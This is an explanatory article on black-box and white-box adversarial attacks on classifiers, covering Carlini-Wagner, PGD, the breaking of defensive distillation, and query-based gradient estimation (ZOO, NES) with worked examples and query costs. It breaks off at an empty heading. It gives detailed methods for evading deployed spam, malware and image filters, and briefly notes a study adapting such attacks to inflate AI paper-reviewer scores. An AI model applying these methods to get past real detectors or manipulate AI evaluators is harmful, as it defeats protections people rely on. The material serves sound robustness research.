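# Black-box adversarial attacks on deployed classifiers, and what broken defences have taught

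## What is an adversarial example, and what does an attacker see of a deployed classifier?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "cat", "dog" or "ship" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. A typical example is a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, which a neural network labels as a bus. Adversarial examples matter wherever someone gains from the error, such as a spammer whose message gets delivered or a malware writer whose program passes the scanner. Usually the attacker does not have the classifier itself, which runs on a company's servers, and can only send it inputs and see its outputs. An attack of this kind is called a black-box attack. In a white-box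 attack, the attacker has the whole model.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier works on a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the widely used research dataset CIFAR-10, has three colour values per pixel and so 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes them through layers of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training. At the end stand the logits, one number per class. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into scores that are positive and add up to one:

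$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for cat, dog and ship are 2, 1 and 0, the scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest score, here "cat".

The loss is a single number for how wrong the output is. A common choice is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, this is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker changes only the picture, to raise it. The most useful guide is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of 3,072 numbers giving how fast the loss would rise if each colour value increased slightly. Anyone who has the weights can compute it exactly.

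At some point between a picture labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", the top two scores tie and the label changes. All such points form the decision boundary. An attacker looks for an input on the far side of that boundary that is still close to the original.

### What counts as a small change

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its true class, $x'$ for the changed input and $C$ for the label the classifier gives. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

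$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \ne y,$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest change allowed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that many papers also require the classifier to have been right about $x$ in the first place.

Researchers commonly use three distances, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) builds a separate attack for each. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest single difference. If the three pixels of a grey picture change by 0.03, 0 and −0.04, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 0.05 and the L∞ distance is 0.04.

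For CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and may change all 3,072 values in the image at once by up to the same amount. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set this budget for its public leaderboard of attack-resistant classifiers, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of the ImageNet dataset. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still used both figures. Much smaller changes can fool an undefended network. In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a single step out of 255.

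Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes work mainly because networks behave much like linear functions. Suppose the lead of "cat" over "dog" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with every weight either 0.02 or −0.02. Shifting each value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the lead would reduce it by about 1.9, more than enough to erase the lead of 1 in the example above. If each shift were in a random direction instead, the effects would mostly cancel, and the lead would typically change by only about 0.035. Random noise is therefore a poor attack, and the attacker has to find out which way to shift each value.

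None of these distances matches human perception well. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the leaderboard's standard attack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot nearly all the images it produces, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. For malicious software, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the changed file still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues accept that the distance-based definition is narrow, but defend it as precise enough to test. They think a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

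Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can be close to meaningless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman. For a defender, however, withstanding untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. The attacker's goal, budget and knowledge make up the threat model, and a claim that a classifier is robust means little without one.

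### Before 2014

People were evading classifiers well before neural networks became good at recognising pictures. Many early spam filters were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word in a message and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked out the best strategy for a spammer who knows all the weights. Their filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages, and it missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought that much knowledge unrealistic, so they let the spammer only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. The median attack needed 10 to 34 word changes and 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list. These medians exclude the runs in which the search never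 got started, which were 16% against one filter and 28% against the other. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), followed the gradient to evade neural networks and other nonlinear detectors of malicious PDF files. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon in image networks. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), they wanted to understand what these networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter a label, expecting the object or its background to change visibly. The changes were almost imperceptible, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples".

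### What the attacker can see

The two spam studies are near opposite ends of a scale of attacker access. At the top of the scale, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. Anyone who attacks a published model has this access, as with the more than 80 classifiers that Croce and colleagues offered for download. A company that builds its product on an unchanged published model gives its attackers the same access.

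At the next level down, the attacker can send any input and gets back the score of every class. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, matched this level and the next two to services of the time. Their example for this level was Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which returned the probability that a picture was unsafe for work. Because there are only two classes, that number gives both scores. Scores help the attacker a great deal because they change before the label does. If a tiny change to the input lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.90, the attacker knows it was in a useful direction. Attacks that rely on this are called score-based attacks.

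Many services return only the top few classes. Google's Cloud Vision service returned up to ten labels, the number varying from query to query, with confidence values that did not add up to one. Returning only the top classes especially hampers targeted attacks, because when the class the attacker wants is not on the list, the attacker gets no score for it and cannot tell whether a change has brought the input closer to that class.

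Other systems show only labels. Google Photos tagged its users' pictures without scores, though in ranked order. A spam filter shows even less, only whether a message gets through. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argued in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that label-only access is the case that matters in practice, because real applications rarely expose scores. An attack that uses only the final label is called a decision-based, label-only or hard-label attack. It is hard because nearly every small change to a picture leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from most queries.

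At the lowest level of access, the attacker cannot query the target at all. An outsider trying to get past a company's internal mail filter, with no account there to test it, is in this situation. The only option left is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it using full access to its gradients, and sends them to the real target in the hope that they work there too. Biggio and colleagues suggested that the attacker could collect the substitute's training data, such as spam and legitimate mail, from another source. If the target does answer a few queries, the attacker can use the answers to label that data, and this is also called a transfer attack.

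Since the earliest experiments, only some adversarial examples built against one model have also fooled another. Szegedy and colleagues trained several small networks on handwritten digits. Images built to fool one network every time caused 20.3% errors in a second network with smaller layers, and images built the same way against the second caused 6.6% errors in the first. Larger random noise caused no errors in either, so the effect is real, but an attacker cannot count on any single image to transfer. Attacks that use substitute models can do far better in some settings, and Brendel and colleagues cite success rates of up to 100% for examples built against several substitutes at once. Targeted attacks transfer less reliably.

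A black-box attacker still knows something about the system at each of these levels. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker knows at least what the system is for, and so roughly what kind of data its makers trained it on. With an image classifier, the attacker also knows that the inputs are pixels.

### What an attack costs

A white-box attacker needs little besides computing time, but a black-box attacker has to query the classifier, and the number of queries the attacker can make, called the query budget, often decides whether an attack is practical. One limit is money. In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries would cost about $2,400. An attacker with one valuable image to get through could easily afford that, but the same expense for each of thousands of images would be ruinous. Queries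 also take time. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reported a limit of 1,800 requests a minute on Google's vision service, and at that rate a million queries take a little over nine hours.

The attacker also risks being noticed. Searching for an adversarial example means sending many small variations of one picture, which few honest customers do. Chen and colleagues remark that an operator could treat such a stream of queries as fraud and filter it out. All three problems grow with the number of queries, so researchers studying black-box attacks have put much of their effort into reducing it.

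### Robust accuracy and adaptive attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attacker has made the most damaging changes the budget allows. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard at 8/255 with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test pictures, the model mislabels about 640 without an attack, and the attack causes roughly another 1,830 errors.

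The second of these figures, robust accuracy, is published as an upper bound on the true value. The definition covers every possible change within the budget, and nobody can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is intractable in general, even for very simple networks. Testers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the classifier still gets right. If the attacks were weak or their settings were badly chosen, the true robust accuracy is lower than the published one, and readers can't tell this from the published number alone.

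The choice of attack therefore matters a great deal when testing a defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defender has settled on a defence, knowing how that defence works. Carlini and colleagues hold that tests without adaptive attacks are of very limited use, since existing attacks are only known to work against existing defences. A new defence may make the gradients useless to the attacker (gradient masking) without removing the adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes adaptive attacks as the de facto standard for evaluating defences.

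Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. Against a nonlinear version of the detector, the attack worked on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they supposed that the nonlinearity protected it. But their strategy suited linear classifiers. Once the gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers existed, Šrndić and Laskov used it against nonlinear PDF detectors and found those vulnerable as well.

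## How is the search for an adversarial example written as an optimisation problem?

The gradient attack that worked on nonlinear PDF detectors is an optimisation-based attack: the attacker writes down a quantity to make as small or as large as possible and lets a standard algorithm search for the change. The most direct version asks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner state it as

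$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $\delta$ is the change, $t$ the target label and $n$ the number of colour values. The last condition keeps the result a valid picture.

The condition on the label makes the problem hard to solve. As the pixels change, the label stays the same and then suddenly switches, so it has no slope for an algorithm to follow. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the problem as NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. An exact method exists for some kinds of network, but it requires too much computation to be practical on large ones.

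In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the condition with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the ordinary training loss for the target label, trying different weights to find the smallest change that produced that label. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), this method would give the exact answer, but for a neural network it gives an approximation.

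### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty and reworked the details. The L2 version of their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is a loss that drops to zero or below exactly when the classifier gives the label $t$, and $c$ sets how much the loss counts against the distance.

They tried seven candidates for $f$ on MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. With the training loss that earlier attacks had used, the search always succeeded, but its changes were about a quarter larger than those of the best candidate. Three losses built on the softmax scores found an adversarial example for a random target only about half the time. Near the original picture, the target's score is almost flat, so the search needs a very large $c$ to make progress. For one of these losses, the working value of $c$ averaged a million.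 A little further on, the score rises steeply, and the same $c$ makes the distance term negligible. The target's logit changes almost linearly on the way from the original to the adversarial example, so a single $c$ suits the whole path.

The loss they settled on therefore uses the logits, written $Z$:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

The inner part is the score of the strongest other class minus the target's score. Reducing this difference improves the objective only until the target is ahead by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the search stops at the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ gives an adversarial example that the model misclassifies with more confidence, but it requires a larger change to the input.

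The next detail is the pixel range. An attacker can clip each value back into range after every step, but clipping interferes with algorithms that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead express each pixel through a new variable $w_i$:

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right).$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is. A $w_i$ of 0 gives 0.5, and a $w_i$ of 3 gives 0.998. The algorithm can then move $w$ freely, and its basic update is

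$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \left[\|x'(w) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'(w))\right],$$

with step size $\eta$. In practice they used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each coordinate and got to equally good answers faster. The choice between clipping and tanh mattered much less than the choice of loss.

The value of $c$ still has to be chosen. If it is too small, the search stays near the original and never changes the label. If it is too large, the search crosses the boundary by the easiest route and ends up further from the original than necessary. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image.

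A toy case with numbers shows what $c$ does. Take a picture of two mid-grey pixels whose logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship. Suppose that adding $a$ to the first pixel and $b$ to the second turns the cat logit into $2 - 2a + 3b$ and the dog logit into $1 + a - b$, and leaves the ship at 0. The cat's lead over the dog is then $1 - 3a + 4b$. The quickest way to shrink it is to raise the first pixel and lower the second in the ratio 3 to 4, which removes 5 from the lead per unit of L2 distance. Along that line, at distance $d$, the attack minimises

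$$d^2 + c \cdot \max(1 - 5d,\, 0).$$

With $c = 0.04$, the minimum is at $d = 0.1$, where the cat logit is still higher by 0.5, so the attack fails. With $c = 0.08$, the minimum is at $d = 0.2$, where $a = 0.12$, $b = -0.16$ and both logits equal 1.28. This is the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. Setting $\kappa = 0.5$ would move the minimum to $d = 0.3$, where the dog logit is higher by 0.5.

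The attack needs adjusting for the other two distances. L0 only counts the changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until the remaining pixels are too few to produce an adversarial example. L∞ depends only on the largest change, and plain gradient descent on it swings back and forth between two pixels as each in turn becomes the most changed. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, which it repeatedly lowers.

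On ordinary networks, all three versions succeeded on every picture. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the L2 version needed an average distance of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the best earlier method. The L∞ version improved less on earlier methods, and in the easiest cases on CIFAR-10, a simple method that repeatedly steps along the sign of the gradient found slightly smaller changes.

### Projected gradient descent

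That simpler method belongs to a second family, which fixes the size of the change in advance and makes the loss as large as possible within it. Its standard form is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. For an L∞ budget $\epsilon$ the update is

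$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\right)\right).$$

Each step moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ for the true class $y$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

In the toy example, the loss rises if the first pixel goes up and the second goes down. With a budget of 0.15 and steps of 0.06, PGD shifts each pixel by a total of 0.06 after one step, 0.12 after two and 0.18 after three, which the projection cuts to 0.15. The cat logit's lead over the dog logit falls from 1 to 0.58, then 0.16, then −0.05, where the logits are 1.25 for cat and 1.30 for dog. With a budget of 0.1 the attack would have failed, because the cat logit would still have been 0.3 higher. The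 PGD result is further from the original than the Carlini-Wagner result in L2 (0.21 against 0.20) but closer in L∞ (0.15 against 0.16).

The two families also measure different things. PGD gives the robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack gives the distance from each picture to the adversarial example it finds.

A network's loss has many peaks, so PGD could easily end on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, which was too optimistic for PGD's usual settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the usual training loss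 as two reasons why PGD can fail. Across 43 defended models, the best standard setting of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the training loss and 50.42% with Carlini and Wagner's logit difference. The parts of the two attacks are interchangeable, and the logit difference has probably outlasted the rest of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Newer methods now outperform the original Carlini-Wagner attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of gradient attacks under a common limit of 2,000 passes through the model. DDN led the L2 ranking, with automated versions of PGD close behind, and the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10. The limit disadvantages an attack that by default takes thousands of steps for each value of $c$. The L2 version remains a common benchmark, usually alongside PGD or the fast gradient sign method.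 *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) runs it with $\kappa = 0$ and reports the mean distance. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) adapts it to raise the scores that AI systems give when reviewing scientific papers.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test one particular defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), by Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and colleagues, proposed to harden a network by changing its softmax during training:

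$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The constant $T$ is called the temperature, and at $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A high temperature evens out the scores. At $T = 100$, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and uses it to score every training picture. A second network of the same design then learns from those scores instead of the plain labels, again at the high temperature. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 when the second network is put into use. The scores were meant to teach the second network a smoother function, because they show, for instance, that a badly written 7 also resembles a 1.

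Defensive distillation did very well in its first tests. Papernot and colleagues tested it against an attack that uses a saliency map, which ranks pixels by their effect on the output, to choose a few pixels to change drastically. At $T = 100$, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the success rate of the fast gradient sign method fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% on MNIST. The original paper also considered an attacker who knew about the defence, and concluded that "it is not clear how he could exploit this".

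What had changed was mostly the scale of the logits. To give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 100$, a network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0. Back at $T = 1$, those logits give the first class a score that rounds to exactly 1, the second about $10^{-44}$ and the third about $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and soon round to zero. Croce and Hein write out the gradient of the training loss, which simplifies to

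$$\nabla_x(-\ln p_y) = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

When $p_y$ is 1 and every other score is 0, the softmax has saturated and every term of the gradient is 0, so an attack that follows the gradient stays where it started. Carlini and Wagner measured this effect in the logits, whose absolute values for a picture summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

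Papernot and colleagues had also seen the vanishing gradients. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of 10,000 test pictures without distillation and for 7,908 with it. They took this as evidence that the network had become smoother. But multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every picture's label and the decision boundary unchanged. The cat's lead becomes 100 times larger but also shrinks 100 times faster as the pixels change, so an attack on the logit difference crosses the boundary at the same place, with a smaller $c$.

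Using logits was not enough to break distilled networks, since the original saliency-map attack used them and also failed. That attack weighted every logit equally, including those of classes that had no chance of being predicted, and distillation magnified this flaw. The Carlini-Wagner loss compares only the target class's logit with the largest logit among the other classes.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), also from July, Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence with a modified saliency-map attack. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax and made two other small changes. The modified attack reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded only 86% of the time, though they had tuned it for distilled ones. Their full attack followed within weeks.

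| Attack | Dataset | Success without distillation | Success with distillation, $T = 100$ | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | MNIST | 95.89% | 0.45% | Papernot and colleagues |
| Saliency map | CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 5.11% | Papernot and colleagues |
| Fast gradient sign | MNIST | 88.03% | under 1.5% | Papernot and McDaniel |
| Saliency map, logits divided by $T$ | MNIST | 86% | 96.4% | Carlini and Wagner |
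| Carlini-Wagner, all three distances | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | Carlini and Wagner |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. On MNIST the average L2 distance for a random target rose only from 1.76 to 2.2, and it showed no relation to the temperature. On CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60, though image changes of this size are still hard to see.

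Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a targeted version of the method defeats it, and argues that success depends on having a target, not on sophistication. The gradient formula supports this. If the loss is $-\ln p_t$ for a target with a score near zero, the gradient is close to $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t$, which does not vanish as long as the software takes the logarithm before the score rounds to zero.

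In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, inventors of the original defence, accepted that attackers could now evade it, and attributed this to gradient masking. Their revised version adds a class for suspicious inputs, but on MNIST the Carlini-Wagner type of attack still succeeded at some settings of $\kappa$. A label-only attack later succeeded against distilled networks too.

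### Two tests for future defences

Carlini and Wagner asked anyone proposing a defence to run two tests, one of which is to attack the defended model directly with a strong attack. They wanted this test to include the L2 distance because they expected a defence that stops their L2 attack to stop their other two attacks as well. If an attack fails, the defender should also find out why. The saliency-map attack had failed for a superficial reason, and a small repair made it work.

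The second test is a transfer attack, which uses a large $\kappa$ to build high-confidence examples on an undefended model and then tries them on the defended one. An example that barely crosses the undefended model's boundary may still be on the correct side of the defended model's boundary, and a wide margin makes that less likely. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. Against a distilled network, it reached 100% at $\kappa = 40$. The test needs no gradients from the defended model, so it can expose a defence that blocks them completely.

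## How can an attacker estimate gradients from a classifier's scores?

Building a substitute model is one way to manage without the target's gradients. If the target returns scores, the attacker can also measure its gradients directly, by changing the input slightly and watching how far the scores move. This is the method of finite differences. For a loss $f$ and a single colour value $x_i$, the estimate is

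$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. In the earlier two-pixel picture, the cat's lead over the dog was $1 - 3a + 4b$. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 gives a lead of 0.97, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 1.03. The difference of −0.06, divided by 0.02, is a slope of −3. Two more queries give a slope of 4 for the second pixel. The attacker now has the whole gradient and can use it in any white-box attack.

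The drawback of this method is the number of queries, since each gradient takes two per colour value and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. A CIFAR-10 picture needs 6,144 queries for one gradient. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier in many of these experiments, takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 colour values. One gradient therefore needs 536,406 queries, which would cost about $1,290 at Clarifai's 2018 price.

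### ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, found ways to reduce the number of queries. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which uses only a function's values, not its derivatives. They kept the Carlini-Wagner objective but replaced each logit, which a black-box attacker cannot see, with the logarithm of that class's score. They found the logarithm essential, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all of the score to one class. Dividing one softmax score by another cancels the common denominator, so $\ln p_i - \ln p_t = z_i - z_t$. If the service returns every score with enough decimal places, the attacker can therefore compute exactly the logit difference that Carlini and Wagner used.

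ZOO also avoids measuring the whole gradient before each step. It picks 128 colour values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values, then repeats with a new batch. On small pictures this worked almost as well as having the weights. Untargeted attacks succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 picture, with average L2 distances of 1.50 and 0.20, compared with 1.48 and 0.18 for the white-box attack. Targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% and 96.8% of the time, while targeted Carlini-Wagner examples built on a substitute model succeeded only 26.7% and 5.3% of the time.

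For ImageNet pictures, the attack needed three further techniques to keep the search manageable. First, it optimises a coarse noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size before adding it to the picture. This leaves 3,072 variables, 87 times fewer than before. A pattern this coarse may not be able to produce an adversarial example, so the second technique, used for difficult cases, is a hierarchical attack that starts coarse and later refines the pattern to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 pixels, keeping the noise found so far. Third, at these finer sizes, the attack uses importance sampling to choose which values to measure. It favours regions where the noise has already changed a lot, so fewer queries go to corners and edges that hardly affect the label.

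Untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 that used only the smaller search space succeeded on 88.9% of 150 pictures. Each attack could use up to 384,000 queries, fewer than estimating one full gradient would take. The changes to the pictures had an average L2 distance of 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested all three savings together on only one picture, trying to make the network classify a bagel as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded at batch 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling it needed 17,403 batches, and without the hierarchical scheme it had not succeeded after 20,000. One picture is too few to show how much each saving helps in general.

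### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas and colleagues used a different estimator, called natural evolution strategies (NES). Let $F(x)$ be the score of the class the attacker wants. NES works with the average of this score over random noise around the picture:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma\delta)\right] = \int F(\theta)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and $\pi$ is the probability density of the noisy picture $\theta = x + \sigma\delta$. Only $\pi$ depends on $x$, so differentiating $J$ means differentiating $\pi$, whose formula the attacker knows. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\ln\pi$, and $\nabla_x \ln \pi = (\theta - x)/\sigma^2 = \delta/\sigma$ for normal noise,

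$$\nabla J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma\delta)\, \delta\right].$$

The expression no longer contains the derivative of $F$, so the attacker can add noise to the picture, read the score, multiply the noise by the score, and average the products over many queries.

Done this way, the average would be very unreliable. For small $\sigma$, the score is approximately $F(x) + \sigma\, g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the true gradient, so each query contributes

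$$\frac{F(x)}{\sigma}\,\delta + (g \cdot \delta)\,\delta.$$

The second term averages to $g$. The first averages to zero, but with a score of 0.5 and the $\sigma$ of 0.001 that Ilyas and colleagues used, it is 500 times the noise itself and swamps the signal. They therefore drew the noise in pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, which cancels the first term. With $m$ pairs, and so $2m$ queries, the estimate becomes

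$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[F(x + \sigma\delta_i) - F(x - \sigma\delta_i)\right] \delta_i.$$

Each pair is a finite difference along a random direction. In the two-pixel picture, where the gradient of the cat's lead is (−3, 4), suppose the first direction is (1, −1). The slope along it is −7, so the pair contributes −7 × (1, −1) = (−7, 7). If the second direction is (1, 1), the slope is 1 and the pair contributes (1, 1). The average of the two contributions is (−3, 4), which equals the gradient. The first pair alone gives the right sign for both pixels, but the second gives the wrong sign for the first pixel.

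Random directions save queries because an attack under an L∞ budget uses only the signs of the gradient and moves every colour value by the same amount. Measuring a single pixel gives one sign reliably, whereas measuring along a random direction gives weak evidence about all of them. If the $d$ entries of the gradient are all about the same size, NES gets each sign right with a probability of roughly $\tfrac12 + 0.4\sqrt{m/d}$. For Inception-v3 and 11,550 queries, this is about 56%, and a small step along these signs changes the loss by about 12% as much as a step along the exact ones. The same number of queries spent on single pixels would determine 2.2% of the signs and achieve 2.2% of the change. Under an L2 budget, random directions lose this advantage, and the two estimates are on average equally close in direction to the true gradient.

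An attack can succeed even if its estimate gets the signs of the gradient's components right only slightly more often than chance. In *Prior Convictions* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry set a random 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random, so that about 60% were right. A single step of 0.05 along those signs fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet pictures.

### Three restricted settings

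Ilyas and colleagues ran NES with projected gradient descent, estimating each gradient from 50 noisy copies of the picture. They attacked Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a randomly chosen target class for each picture. This budget equals 12.75/255, about three times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and changes of this size are visible. They tested three kinds of restricted access to the classifier.

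In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the scores but can make only a limited number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues' attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They report that this is two to three orders of magnitude fewer than earlier gradient-estimation attacks needed. They did not compare it directly with ZOO, because ZOO searches for adversarial examples at a small L2 distance, while their attack works within a fixed L∞ budget.

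In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees only the top class and its score. The attack starts from a picture of the target class, so that the target's score is visible, and moves towards the original. It alternates between tightening the limit on the distance from the original, as far as possible without losing the target label, and following NES gradient estimates to raise the target's score again. This succeeded on 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries.

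In the label-only setting there is no score to follow, so the attack has to construct one. Ilyas and colleagues define a rank score $R(x) = k - \text{rank}(t \mid x)$, where $k$ is the number of labels the service lists, and average it over small random changes:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim U[-\mu, \mu]}\left[R(x + \delta)\right].$$

When the service returns only a single label, the attacker can add random noise to copies of the picture and count how many still get the target label. Every copy keeps the label if the picture is well inside the target's region, but some lose it if the picture is close to the decision boundary. The share of copies that keep the label therefore changes gradually, unlike the label itself, and the attack can use it in place of the target's score.

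The attacker has to repeat the count for every point that NES examines. With 50 copies for each of 50 points, one gradient estimate takes 2,500 queries. The label-only attack succeeded on 90 of 100 pictures, with a median of 2.7 million queries per picture, which would cost about $6,500 at Clarifai's price.

### Reusing earlier estimates

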